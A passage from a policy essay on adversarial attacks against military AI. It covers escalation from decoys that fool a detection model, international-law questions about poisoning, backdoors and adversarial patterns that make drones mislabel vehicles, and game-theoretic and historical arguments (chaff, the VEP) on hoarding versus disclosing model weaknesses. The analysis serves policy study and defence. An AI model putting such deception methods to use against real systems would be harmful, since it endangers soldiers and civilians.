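In the discussion, participants gave more weight to an attack's target, damage and casualties than to whether AI had guided it. But everyone in the scenario knew that drones were attacking, so nobody faced the hardest part of counter-AI, which is deciding whether an alarm is real, or whether a system failed by itself or through sabotage. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how leaders would react to a deceived warning system. Kunertova also does not report the number of participants or their individual rankings, so readers cannot tell how much participants disagreed.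 The participants' reasons are more useful. They objected that a nuclear pulse would set a precedent and encourage other states to acquire such weapons, and readers can judge that argument without knowing how many people supported it.

The study's scenarios combine two questions: whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage, and whether it makes their adversaries feel more threatened.

| | Adversaries do not feel more threatened | Adversaries feel more threatened |
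|---|---|---|
| AI gives a real advantage | "Guarded opportunism", the most plausible | "Brave new world", less likely but the most dangerous |
| AI gives no decisive advantage | "AI fatigue", the least likely, kept as a control | "Minority report", in which hype drives strategy |

In "minority report", the AI does not work as well as its makers promised, but leaders still race to field unfinished weapons and treat an opponent's better surveillance as a threat to their nuclear forces. Deception could be especially dangerous there, because an army that overrates its own AI is more likely to act on a false output. The judgements of likelihood are the study's own and come without probabilities.

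### RAND Europe's study for the British foreign ministry

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which its European branch published on 29 September, deals more directly with attacks on AI, in both military systems and critical national infrastructure. The ministry has commissioned related work for several years through its Strategic Stability Programme, according to RAND's *Implications of emerging technologies on strategic stability* (2024). A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating a conflict. Because this definition depends on what states believe, a false belief about an enemy's AI could upset stability as much as a real weakness.

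The researchers analysed five scenarios to illustrate the range of possible consequences. This method can reveal a danger that planners had overlooked, but not how likely it is.

One finding is that real or perceived vulnerabilities in AI would make British defence less credible to adversaries and allies. An ally that doubted British targeting software might refuse to fire at targets the software identified, and would then get little benefit from it even if it worked perfectly.

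RAND Europe also finds that attacks on AI may tip the offence-defence balance towards offence. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* partly supports this, arguing that a cyberattack on such a system often takes less expertise and money than designing and training it, and that making AI more resilient often reduces its performance. But the cost of building a model is a poor guide to which side has the advantage. How often attacks succeed and how cheaply the victim can recover matter more, and Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that real enemies would find it hard to design attacks meant to hide objects. The side that attacks a model may also be the one defending its territory. If an invader uses drones to find the defenders' guns, a pattern that hides the guns helps the defence.

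The other findings concern attribution and accidents. A state may be unable to tell an attack from a malfunction. Even when it is sure it was attacked, it may not know who was responsible, and the spread of these techniques to non-state groups adds more suspects. Some communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attacker aiming at the conventional side could hit nuclear command by accident.

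RAND Europe recommends six kinds of action:

- Discuss attacks on AI in international forums on AI governance.
- Share information about threats and incidents with allies.
- Review serious incidents afterwards to find their causes.
- Build expertise among diplomats and defence officials as well as technical staff.
- Strengthen military systems and infrastructure, with fallback options and plans for recovery.
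- Develop clear red lines, possible responses, and channels for communicating with adversaries.

### Ambiguity or clear red lines

Both studies treat confusion between failure and interference as a main danger, and both recommend backup systems and wider expertise. They differ over what to tell an adversary. Kunertova wants NATO's members to agree among themselves on what would trigger a response, but to warn publicly only that interfering with NATO's decision-support systems could have serious consequences. The exact thresholds and the workings of sensitive systems would stay secret.

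Hiding how a system works makes it harder to attack but does little to build the credibility that concerns RAND Europe, because an ally that cannot inspect the system has to trust that it is resilient. If thresholds are undisclosed, an adversary may be cautious, or it may cross one without knowing. A clear red line avoids that accident, but the adversary then knows how much it can do without being punished. The line is also hard to enforce if the victim cannot prove that anyone crossed it.

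Kunertova asks whether poisoning an adversary's data would count as an offensive cyber operation. NATO would need an answer before it could set a red line, publicly or privately. The answer would also constrain NATO's own conduct, because a government that called poisoning an act of aggression would find it harder to justify poisoning anyone else's data.

### How a false warning could escalate

Suppose two neighbouring countries, Red and Blue, are in a crisis. Red has 40 mobile missile launchers, which normally stay in their garrisons. Blue uses a model to find them in satellite images, and its warning software treats many launchers in the field as a sign that Red is about to attack.

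Red fears that Blue will strike first, so it moves ten launchers out of their garrisons to protect them and surrounds them with 30 decoys. Blue's model mistakes the decoys for launchers and counts 40 in the field, and the warning software reports that an attack is probably imminent.

Blue's officers look for confirmation. They intercept no radio traffic from the launchers, but radio silence would also fit a surprise attack. A second program gives the same result as the first because it uses the same images. Blue therefore disperses its own missiles and puts its aircraft on alert. Red's commanders know that most of the launchers in the field are fake, so they may not realise how threatened Blue feels. To them, Blue's alert looks like preparation for the strike they feared. They send out the other 30 real launchers, so all 40 are now in the field, as Blue's model had indicated.

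The sequence can stop at any of five steps: the model must count the decoys as real, Blue's officers must believe it, Blue must mobilise, Red must misread the mobilisation, and Red must respond in kind. If each step had an even chance of happening once the previous ones had, the whole sequence would follow about 3% of incidents. Even at that rate, frequent incidents would create a considerable risk of escalation.

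Now suppose Blue sends a reconnaissance aircraft before Red responds, and it finds nothing at several positions where the model reported launchers. Red may have packed up its decoys, or the model may have mistaken farm machinery for launchers. If malfunctions cause nine false reports for every one caused by deception in quiet times, a given false report has a 10% chance of being due to deception. In a crisis Red has more reason to deceive, and if deception becomes nine times as frequent, that chance rises to 50%. But a crisis also produces unusual movements that were missing from the model's training images. If malfunctions triple as a result, the chance is only 25%. Officers who consider Red's motives but not the model's added malfunctions will attribute too many false reports to deception.

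If Blue mistakes a malfunction for an attack, it may conclude that Red is trying to blind it before a strike. If it mistakes deception for a malfunction, it may switch the system off for repair and miss Red's next real movement. RAND Europe's review of incidents could establish which it was, but perhaps only after the crisis.

A telephone line between the two governments would be of limited help. Red could assure Blue that it was not about to attack, but it would say the same if it were. To be more convincing, Red would have to reveal that most of the launchers were decoys, which would expose the real ones.

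Having time to check would help more. Kunertova recommends delegating command authority in advance for crises that leave little time, so that NATO does not become paralysed. But in this example, delegation could remove the delay in which the aircraft checks the positions. American officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship because they looked at the report again. Delegation is safer for responses that a commander can reverse, such as jamming, than for strikes.

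If both sides automated their responses, their systems could react to each other faster than people could follow. An essay in IEEE Spectrum compares this danger with stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading programs reacted to one another until prices collapsed. Markets now have rules to limit such interactions, and exchanges can suspend trading. No comparable authority could halt two hostile armies, so each would have to build pauses into its own system and trust that the other had done the same.

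### Lawful ruses, perfidy and attacks

Deception can also kill bystanders. Homeland Security News Wire points out that an army that poisons data may harm civilians even if it only means to fool a targeting system. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2024), Kwik asks which side is responsible for such harm under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

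Kwik finds no binding rule written specifically for deceiving AI. He reasons from general treaties, chiefly the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and from non-binding expert manuals. This method can show which answers fit the existing rules and where there are gaps between those rules, but not how states would behave or what a court would decide.

Deceiving an enemy's technology is generally a lawful ruse, like camouflage or false radio signals. If a deceived weapon destroys a house, the law normally attributes the destruction to the side that fired it, as it would if misdirection had made a bomb miss its target.

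Perfidy means pretending to have a status that the law protects, such as civilian or medical worker, so that the enemy holds fire. The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. If the pretence brings a military advantage but nobody is killed, injured or captured, Kwik calls it "simple perfidy".

A deception might also count as an attack. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and a sticker is not violent. Since the spread of cyberattacks, however, lawyers have increasingly looked at whether an act has violent effects, and many add that its author must have intended or foreseen them. Kwik applies this test according to what the deceiver is trying to achieve:

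| What the deceiver wants the enemy's system to do | Does the deception count as an attack? |
|---|---|
| Strike its own side | Yes |
| Strike civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its fire on anything | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make errors of any kind | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Miss or ignore a target | Usually not |

If deceiving an adversary's system amounts to an attack, the deceiving side must check that the system will strike only lawful targets. It must also take feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians, and it must not go ahead if it expects that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the deception is not an attack, the deceiving side must still take constant care to spare civilians, but it does not have to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. In both cases, the system's owner keeps its own legal duties,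 because one side's breach does not release the other.

Kwik considers poisoning training data less likely to count as an attack, because an army that does so often cannot foresee when or where the enemy will use the model. A backdoor is the most likely to count, because the army chooses when to trigger it. As a result, someone who poisons a targeting model without knowing where it will operate may owe civilians fewer precautions than someone who triggers a backdoor on an empty road, even though the first act could kill many more people.

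### A military truck that a model labels an ambulance

Suppose Red paints an army truck with a pattern that makes Blue's drone software label it an ambulance. A person would see a truck with odd paint. This is plausible because researchers have already made a vision-language model label a picture of a tank an ambulance, though only by changing the image digitally. Painting a large red cross on the truck would misuse a protected emblem, however the software classified it, but the pattern contains no emblem that a person would recognise.

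Kwik prefers the view that only a human can be the victim of perfidy, because a machine merely carries out its program. On that view, the pattern is a ruse if the drone decides whether to fire without a human. If the software shows the label to an operator, who calls off the strike to spare what seems to be an ambulance, the pattern has deceived a person and the case for perfidy is much stronger. Whether the paint is lawful could therefore depend on which kind of drone is overhead, and Red might not know. Kwik recognises an alternative view that treats the software as an extension of its owner's will, so that deceiving the software counts as deceiving its owner.

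The purpose of the rule favours this alternative. Armies will spare ambulances only while they can trust that ambulances are genuine. Suppose Blue's software labels 50 vehicles as ambulances, and Blue discovers that 20 of them are army trucks. Blue may stop the software from sparing vehicles with that label, and the 30 real ambulances would lose this protection, whether or not a human had seen the labels. But a soldier on trial for perfidy could reasonably object that the Protocol refers to an adversary's confidence and that software has none. States could remove the doubt by agreeing on an explicit ban.

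Red's intention matters too. If Red designed the pattern to produce the label "ambulance", it set out to exploit the protection. Intent to abuse the law is harder to establish if Red wanted any label except "truck" and got "ambulance" by chance. An attacker who cannot query the enemy's model may never learn which label the pattern produced. The striped Russian trucks probably fall under the second case, because their paint seems meant only to prevent recognition, as camouflage does.

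The seriousness of the breach depends on how Red then uses the truck. If the truck delivers ammunition and returns, the deception is simple perfidy at most. If its crew uses the label to get close to Blue's soldiers and then shoots them, Red has killed by perfidy, provided that deceiving the software legally counts as deceiving Blue.

The pattern is unlikely to be an attack in itself, since it makes the drone less violent. Some lawyers might disagree if the pattern seriously damaged Blue's military capacity. Kwik thinks the disagreement would make little practical difference, because hiding a target adds little risk to civilians and so calls for few precautions. But unlike most disguises, this one endangers the crews and patients of real ambulances.

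### Civilian vehicles that a model labels military

Suppose instead that Red gives drivers roof stickers that make Blue's drones label civilian cars as military vehicles. Such false positives are possible, at least in a laboratory. Kwik recounts that in 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle with around 90% confidence, even when they turned it.

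If Red wants Blue to kill the drivers, perhaps to turn the public against Blue, using the stickers is an attack on civilians and possibly a war crime, even though Blue's weapons kill the drivers.

Red might claim that it only wanted Blue to waste missiles. In Kwik's historical parallel, British false reports in the Second World War led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake, although the British presumably wanted only to protect their military targets. Under his test, Red is still attacking if it could reasonably foresee that Blue would hit the cars. Red would then have to take precautions, and an obvious one would be to put the stickers on empty wrecks in a field. Blue would waste just as many missiles on the wrecks, so Red would struggle to justify using cars with people in them.

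Other authorities are more lenient towards the deceiver. The Oslo Manual, which a group of experts published in 2020, treats people who hack an enemy's weapon as responsible for the resulting violence if they choose the targets, or if they intend the weapon to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately. If they merely foresee that it will strike indiscriminately, they may breach the duty of care, but the duties of an attacker seem to stay with the weapon's owner. The lawyer William Boothby similarly distinguishes a "parry", which turns violence away from its intended target without taking over the weapon, as when a jammer sends a missile off course. The stickers are harder to call a parry, because Red decided which vehicles would carry them.

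Kwik goes further than the Oslo Manual because even a careful owner may be unable to detect a deceptive pattern before the weapon fires. If Blue kept the duties of an attacker in that case, nobody who knew of the danger would have to weigh the risk to the drivers. His rule assigns those duties to Red because Red knows of the danger.

Blue also bears responsibility. It must monitor its systems and make them resistant to foreseeable deceptions. If an officer could have seen on the video that the target was a family car, a false label is a poor excuse for firing. How far Red could foresee the harm also depends on whether it expected a person to check the target. An enemy accused of directing Ukrainian drones at civilian cars could quote Brave1's assurance that a human always authorises a strike, and argue that it had expected the operator to refuse.

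## Why a state might keep an AI weakness secret: the theory

A state that finds a weakness in an AI system has to decide whether to fix or disclose it. Suppose engineers in one state, Blue, find a roof pattern that makes a popular object detector miss vehicles. Blue's drones and those of its adversary, Red, probably carry similar detectors. Blue can keep the weakness secret and change nothing, quietly fix only its own detectors, or disclose the weakness so that suppliers, allies, civilians and Red can all make repairs.

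Most of the theory about whether to keep a weakness secret concerns ordinary software flaws or Cold War military secrets. It applies only partly to AI, because machine learning differs from ordinary software in who can fix a flaw and how well the fix works.

### Why both sides have the same weakness

Few developers build a vision model from scratch. Many download a published one and train it further on their own pictures, so two hostile armies and a port authority may all start from the same weights. Anyone who downloads those weights has white-box access to the original model. Further training may weaken an attack built on the original, but attacks often transfer even between models that share only a design or a dataset. Poisoned text on the public web can likewise reach developers in any country.

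Some weaknesses affect far more systems than others. Nearly every neural network is vulnerable to some gradient-based attack, while a particular roof pattern may fool only a few detectors. If Blue has planted a backdoor in a model that only Red uses, Blue has no systems of its own to repair and no civilians to protect. Deciding whether to keep a flaw secret is hardest when the flaw is in a popular public model. If the cameras that check lorries at a port use the same detector as Blue's drones, smugglers who discover the roof pattern can exploit it for as long as Blue keeps it secret.

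### How a quiet fix can give the secret away

*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010), a game-theory paper about software flaws, assumes that a state can use a flaw for attack or for defence but not both. Private companies maintain most software, and they normally release repairs as public patches, which an adversary can install too. The paper considers secret patches arranged with the government, but sets them aside because they would make an adversary suspicious.

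A secret fix is more practical for military AI. An army that has its own copy of a model can retrain it on classified images without telling the supplier or changing the public version. Red would not see the new weights unless it stole or captured them.

Retraining can still leave traces. Blue has to photograph or simulate vehicles with the pattern, and the people who prepare those pictures learn what the problem is. If Blue asks the supplier for help and the supplier publishes a new version, Red can build thousands of attacks on the old version and see which ones fail on the new one. Red can also drive vehicles with various patterns past Blue's drones to get a rough idea of which vehicles the detector now recognises. Blue would reveal less by adding a radar cross-check or having analysts watch more raw video, because it might do either for many other reasons.

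### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate how the choice depends on gains, losses and the cost of a fix. Blue expects a military gain of 20 if the weakness stays secret and a loss of 27 if its own systems stay exposed. A fix costs 5. Fixing its systems quietly cuts Blue's expected gain to 14, for example because Red has a 30% chance of noticing the fix and repairing its own systems. The expected loss to civilians is V unless Blue discloses the weakness.

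| Choice | Military gain | Loss from exposure | Cost of fix | Civilian loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it and change nothing | 20 | 27 | 0 | V | −7 − V |
| Fix own systems quietly | 14 | 0 | 5 | V | 9 − V |
| Disclose it | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The quiet fix beats keeping the weakness by 16. V doesn't affect this difference, because civilians stay exposed either way. Disclosure beats the quiet fix when V exceeds 14. If Red's chance of noticing the fix were 60% instead of 30%, that threshold would fall to 8.

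The choice also depends on who makes it. Suppose V is 30, but the military staff who decide give civilian losses only 40% of their true weight. They value the quiet fix at 9 − 12 = −3 and disclosure at −5, so they keep quiet. For the country, the quiet fix is worth 9 − 30 = −21, which is 16 worse than disclosure.

The best choice can also change over time, because Red will eventually replace its model. Suppose that after Blue has paid for its fix, the secret is worth 14 in the first year and its value halves each year after that, while civilians lose 5 every year. The secret is worth more than civilians lose in the first two years, but less in the third, when its value falls to 3.5. Blue would then do better to disclose the weakness after two years than to disclose it at once or never.

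### When no fix removes the weakness

The example assumes a perfect fix, which is optimistic for machine learning. KataGo, for instance, still had its core weakness after training against the attack. If a fix removes only a third of Blue's exposure, Blue still expects to lose 18, and the quiet fix is worth 14 − 5 − 18 − V, or −9 − V. Changing nothing is then slightly better. With these numbers, a fix has to remove at least 41% of the exposure to be worth making.

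If no fix works, disclosure can do harm. Suppose the expected loss of 27 comes from a 45% chance that Red will find the weakness and do damage worth 60. If Blue discloses the weakness, Red is certain to know about it, and Blue's expected loss rises to 60. Red cannot repair its systems either, so Blue may keep its gain of 20, but the military result still falls from −7 to −40. Disclosure would be worthwhile only if it reduced civilian losses by more than 33. It might do so if people who heard the warning stopped relying on the model, but criminals might also learn from it how to exploit the weakness.

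This argument for silence assumes that Red doesn't already know about the weakness. If there is a 90% chance that Red will find it anyway, silence has a military result of −34, and disclosure has to reduce civilian losses by only 6 to be the better choice. Blue could also stop using the model wherever Red might exploit it, without announcing why. That is better than changing nothing if the model's help is worth less to Blue than the 27 it expects to lose.

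### A game between two states

Moore and colleagues treat both states as players, whereas the worked example gives Red fixed odds of finding the weakness and no decision of its own. In their model, either state may discover a flaw in software that both use, and must then stockpile it or disclose it to the maker, who repairs it at once. A state that finds a flaw does not know whether the other has already found and stockpiled it.

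If only one state holds the flaw, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both hold it, these effects cancel out. As long as the flaw stays open, each state also suffers a social cost, δ, from crime and general insecurity. If anyone discloses the flaw, both states score 0. For two equally skilled states and a δ of 0.2, the paper's formulas give these average payoffs, with Red's first:

| | Blue stockpiles | Blue discloses |
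|---|---|---|
| Red stockpiles | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.2, −0.3 |
| Red discloses | −0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

Both states would be better off if both disclosed, but neither can rely on the other to do so. If Blue always discloses, Red scores 0.2 by stockpiling and 0 by disclosing. Stockpiling looks safe to Red because Blue would have disclosed the flaw if it had found it, and the flaw is still open. If Blue stockpiles, Red still does better by stockpiling. Both therefore stockpile and score −0.2, the only outcome in which neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

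A higher social cost (δ) can lead one state to disclose, but both disclose only when δ is 1, its highest possible value. If the states are equally skilled, one discloses and the other stockpiles once δ exceeds one third. If their skills differ, the less capable state is more likely to disclose. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this may not help much in practice, because an unskilled state finds few flaws to disclose.

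Rediscovery matters even more, because a secret flaw is worth less if the other side will probably find it too. In a version of the game with a separate rediscovery rate, r, two equally skilled states both stockpile as long as the social cost, δ, is below (1 − r)/(1 + r). That threshold falls from 0.82 at a rediscovery rate of 10% to 0.05 at 90%. The paper cites a study of Microsoft flaws from 2002 to 2004 in which about 8% were rediscovered before they became public, a rate that favours stockpiling.

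Nobody seems to have published a comparable rediscovery rate for AI weaknesses, and it probably varies widely. Two states that attack the same open model with the same published methods may find different patterns that exploit the same underlying weakness, which counts as rediscovery here. A backdoor's trigger could be almost any word or marking, so a rival is unlikely to guess it. The game therefore predicts that states will hoard backdoors more readily than general weaknesses of popular models.

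The prediction about rediscovery has a mixed record. Moore and colleagues expected restraint in attacking the control systems of power grids and refineries, whose flaws were widely known, and noted that few if any attacks on them had been reported. Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges through their control systems, came to light the same year.

In the paper's second game, a state uses the flaw instead of storing it. If both states know about the flaw, whoever attacks first gains 1 point and the other loses 1. Two evenly matched states both choose to attack, and a state that expects to strike first attacks no matter how skilled its opponent is. States face similar pressure to use many AI deceptions early, because the enemy may retrain its model or use the trick itself. But every attack in the game succeeds at no risk to the attacker, whereas RAND's patches often failed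 to hide a Jeep outdoors.

Both games would change if they allowed a state to repair its own model without disclosing the flaw. In the first, a state might disclose either to protect itself from a rival that holds the same flaw or to avoid the social cost. A state that can fix its model quietly no longer needs to disclose to protect itself, so its only remaining reason is to prevent harm to everyone else. If quiet fixes work well for military AI, states may disclose AI weaknesses less often than software flaws.

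### Capabilities that lose their value once shown

A state can also reveal a weakness to its adversary alone, to impress or deter it. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines this choice for "clandestine capabilities", which depend on an enemy's vulnerability. Long explains in an International Security podcast, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), that all military plans benefit from some secrecy, but a state that mentions a clandestine capability to deter an enemy may lose it if the enemy learns of the vulnerability and fixes it.

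A state should be most willing to reveal a capability if it has other ways to do the same job and the enemy would need a long time to repair the weakness. It should hide a capability that is unique and easy to counter. By this reasoning, Blue should hide a single roof pattern if it has no other way to protect its launchers, since Red could counter the pattern by retraining on a few thousand pictures. Blue could more safely reveal that it can exploit a weakness that survives retraining, especially if it also has good decoys.

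The main historical case is American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept its methods secret because they gave unique warning of a Soviet attack and the Soviets could have countered them fairly easily. The spy John Walker revealed the methods to the Soviets, who built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines nearer home. By the 1980s the Americans could find the submarines again, and admirals spoke about it openly. They believed the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines even if they knew about the problem. A former official said the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

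An AI attack may be harder to reveal safely than this case suggests, because a drone's developers might retrain its detector within days, whereas a submarine takes years to replace. Long also warns that revealing a capability in a crisis may delay the enemy only briefly, since it can back down, repair the vulnerability and return in two years. He sees more value in revealing capabilities in peacetime, when a state can influence what its rival builds. In a major war, he expects states to simply use the capabilities they have.

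In *Article Review 145*, a response from the US Naval War College, Holmes (2020) points out that a state can reveal what it can do while hiding how it does it. Blue could announce that it can mislead Red's drones but keep the pattern secret. Red might not believe the announcement, but to prove it Blue would have to give a demonstration, which Red could film. Holmes also notes that secret weapons often perform badly because their users never practise with them. Blue's troops would need to rehearse with the pattern outdoors, where Red's satellites might see it.

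Revealing a capability can itself harm a rival. A report by CSBA, an American defence think tank, suggests that selective disclosure could lead a rival to spend resources on defences. If Red believes Blue's announcement, it may pay for extra sensors or stop trusting its detectors, even if the pattern hardly works. But other states can also learn from the announcement. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange about Green and Long's article, discusses the risk that clandestine technology will spread.

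Secrecy about AI may also make war more likely. If Red does not know that Blue can blind its drones, it may overestimate its chances and start a war it would otherwise have avoided. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019) extends this concern to a world where AI makes deception so effective that states can no longer judge the military balance. States that know they cannot see what an enemy is hiding are likely to feel insecure. According to the essay, this uncertainty would make states more nervous without consistently helping either attackers or defenders.

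### Chaff

Britain faced a similar choice in the Second World War over chaff, a cheap and simple material it called "Window". According to the Science Museum Group's *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")*, a conducting strip half as long as a radar's wavelength produces the strongest response. Germany's Würzburg radar, which directed anti-aircraft guns, used a wavelength of 53.6 centimetres, so a strip of about 27 centimetres would suit it. A bundle of metallised paper strips weighing a few pounds gave an echo almost exactly like a bomber's.

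That description comes from Churchill, in *"The Hinge of Fate": "Window" Reduces Bomber Losses* (1950). He had suggested the idea in 1937, prompted by his scientific adviser Frederick Lindemann, but secret trials took place only in early 1942. They succeeded, and bomber crews wanted the strips at once. Fighter Command, which defended Britain, wanted to keep the idea secret until it had a countermeasure, because German bombers could copy the trick and blind British radar.

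Churchill called a meeting on 22 June 1943 to settle the argument over chaff. Those present guessed that the Germans had already thought of it. They also judged that Britain would gain more than Germany if both sides used it, because Germany's bomber force was declining while British raids were growing. Their experts expected it to cut bomber losses by more than a third. They agreed to start using it once German imitation could no longer harm operations in Sicily, and gave top priority to countermeasures at home.

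The RAF first dropped chaff over Hamburg on 24 July. By Churchill's account, bomber losses fell to nearly half for some months and never returned to their earlier level, even though the number of German fighters quadrupled. He credits later countermeasures and tactics with maintaining the advantage, so chaff explains only part of the improvement.

Germany had held back for the same reason. When a German technician proposed a similar device, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, had the papers impounded and forbade anyone to mention it. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* also attributes both sides' delay to fear of imitation. Each government was protecting a secret that the other already knew. Secrecy still had some value, because neither side could be sure of this and using chaff would have removed the other's reason to hold back.

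Göring's ban does not seem to have stopped all defensive work. *Düppel considerations*, a page on a specialist history website named after the German code word for chaff, summarises a wartime document, probably from December 1943. The document lists a call for immediate countermeasures in October 1942 and a report on jamming tests in January 1943. Engineers demonstrated a modified radar on 10 August 1943, 17 days after the first strips fell on Hamburg. The earlier research presumably helped them do this so quickly, but hundreds of radars still needed the modification.

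German pilots also adapted by relying less on radar. Over Berlin that August, night fighters found bombers by eye against the light of the raid, according to the Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*. On the second of three Berlin raids, about five weeks after Hamburg, the attackers lost 47 of 622 aircraft, or 7.6%. Bombers that strayed outside the cloud of chaff suffered most, which suggests that the chaff still protected the rest.

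It is hard to say whether Britain waited too long. Suppose it was losing 100 bombers a month and chaff would have saved a third of them. Over a year's delay, it would have lost 400 aircraft that chaff could have saved and, with seven men in each, 2,800 crew. But using chaff earlier would have risked new German raids on British cities while Britain's radar defences were confused. The German bomber force was in decline when it used chaff in the winter and spring of 1943–44. A wartime report in Time described German planes dropping foil over England during a week in which bombers reached London twice but did very little military damage. Churchill thought the timing was about right, but he had helped make the decision.

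Defense News uses chaff as a model for polluting the data of Chinese AI, but the two differ in important ways. Few civilians depended on radar in 1943, so V was close to zero, whereas the same vision or language model may now serve an army and a hospital. Chaff was also easy to discover, because the strips fell to the ground where the enemy could collect them, while poisoned data might mislead a model for years before its owner noticed. A state would therefore feel less pressure than Britain did to find an antidote before using a deception that the enemy might never notice or copy.

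### Lives saved and lives put at risk

Supporters of secrecy can point to the bomber crews who survived because German radar operators were not ready for chaff. If a pattern prevents half the drone strikes on supply lorries, it saves drivers' lives every week until the enemy discovers it. Disclosure would end that protection, and the enemy might not disclose anything in return. In the stockpiling game, a state that discloses while its rival stockpiles gets the worst payoff in the table. Publishing a weakness also reveals it to people who had not found it, which is especially dangerous when repairs are slow or do not work.

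Supporters of disclosure can reply that a state can count the lives it saves more easily than the lives it puts at risk. Blue knows how many of its lorries survived, but it may never learn that a smuggler or terrorist used the same pattern to get past a camera. Blue also cannot confirm that Red is unaware of the weakness, since Red would hide that knowledge for the same reasons. A quiet fix protects Blue's soldiers but not allied troops who use the original model. Blue could warn only its allies, but each government it told would make a leak more likely. Long points out that if Blue told only some allies, they might have to draw up plans and hand them to the others without a full explanation.

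Secrecy also slows research on robustness. Researchers who don't know about an effective attack may keep improving a defence that it would defeat, and other developers may build new products on the same flawed design. But the benefit of disclosure depends on what the state discloses. Disclosing Blue's roof pattern alone would help developers defend only against that pattern. Publishing the method that produced it would help researchers more, but it would also help attackers more.

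The case for secrecy is strongest when a weakness mainly affects military systems, the state is at war, and it has already repaired its own systems. The case is much weaker in peacetime for a flaw in a widely used public model. The military gain is uncertain because an enemy may replace the model before any war begins, and civilians remain at risk in the meantime.

### Does money for attack weaken defence?

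Attack and defence compete for the same specialists, but defenders also need attacks to train and test their models. For example, Derek Jackson, a scientist and night-fighter pilot, ran the 1942 trials of chaff and then took a leading part in developing Britain's countermeasures to it. He could do both because the government had decided that the defenders needed to know what the attackers knew.

An organisation responsible for both attack and defence has mixed motives. *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield*, by Friedman, Moore and Procaccia, describes a potential conflict of interest for American intelligence agencies that must both break into foreign systems and secure their own country's. Putting both jobs in one agency makes it easy for the attackers to tell the defenders about a weakness, but it also means that the people who decide whether to repair a flaw may be the ones who want to use it.

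Suppose ten specialists work on defence, and each finds and repairs one weakness a year. Each could repair two if somebody else found them. The government then moves four of the ten to an attack team, which finds 12 weaknesses a year. If the team hands over all 12, the six remaining defenders can repair them all, two more than before the move. If it hands over none, they find and repair only six. The team has to hand over at least eight for defence to repair as many as before.

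A count of repairs doesn't show who receives them. A military agency might hand over ten of the 12 and repair only classified models, which would make its own forces safer but leave commercial products exposed. DARPA's SABER has a related limit, since it does not pay for repairs. A government that wants attack research to help civilian developers has to give them the findings and, in many cases, the money to act on them.

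## What governments and companies disclose

When an American agency wants to keep secret a software flaw it has found, officials from several departments weigh this against public safety under published rules. Britain has a similar procedure. Both governments wrote their rules for flaws that a supplier can patch, and neither seems to have explained publicly how the rules apply to a pattern that deceives a machine-learning model.

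### The American criteria

*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the charter of the VEP, favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a demonstrable overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. A board decides, with members from the armed forces, intelligence agencies, and civilian departments such as the Treasury and Commerce. Every year it reconsiders the flaws it has allowed agencies to keep secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and also protects American ones, runs the board's secretariat. A 2017 White House statement defended keeping "some select capability" for use against very capable opponents who might otherwise go undetected.

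| What the board considers | Does it fit a weakness in a model? |
|---|---|
| How widely people use the product | Partly, because an attack may also transfer to other products |
| What access an attacker needs, and how likely attackers are to find the flaw | Yes, but two different patterns may exploit one weakness |
| How much users rely on the product, and how much harm an attacker could do | Yes, although the harm depends on what people do with the output |
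| Whether the supplier will produce an effective patch and users will install it | Poorly, because retraining often removes only part of the weakness |
| Whether users can protect themselves in other ways | Yes, for example by adding a second sensor |
| How useful the flaw is for intelligence, military operations or police work | Yes |
| Whether other means would achieve the same result | Yes, since ordinary decoys or camouflage may work as well |
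| What would happen to relations with industry and foreign governments if the secret came out | Yes |

The criterion about patches matters most. If a supplier patches an ordinary flaw and 80% of users install the patch, total exposure falls by 80%. If 80% of users install a retrained detector that the pattern still deceives half the time, exposure falls by only 40%. Attackers learn as much from either disclosure. Officials who applied the charter faithfully would therefore keep more model weaknesses secret than software flaws of equal severity, even if nobody intended to build a stockpile.

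Under the charter, the board can disclose a flaw fully, keep it secret, circulate advice on protection without revealing the flaw, or inform allied governments in secret. If an agency found a roof pattern that hides lorries from a common detector, the board could advise ports to check lorries with a second sensor without mentioning the pattern.

However, a weakness only reaches the board if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. Researchers have known for more than a decade that image models are open to this kind of attack, so a new pattern qualifies if officials regard the pattern itself as the flaw, but not if they regard the general susceptibility as the flaw. The charter also excludes the misuse of a product's ordinary features and the discovery that a product has no security features by design. An agency that wanted to avoid the board could argue that the second of these exclusions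 covers a detector with no defence against patterns. It is even less clear whether the charter covers a backdoor that the agency planted itself, because the charter deals with flaws that the government discovers, not ones it creates.

### The orders of June 2026

President Trump signed two documents on AI and national security in June 2026. Neither sets up a process like the VEP for weaknesses in models, at least in its public text.

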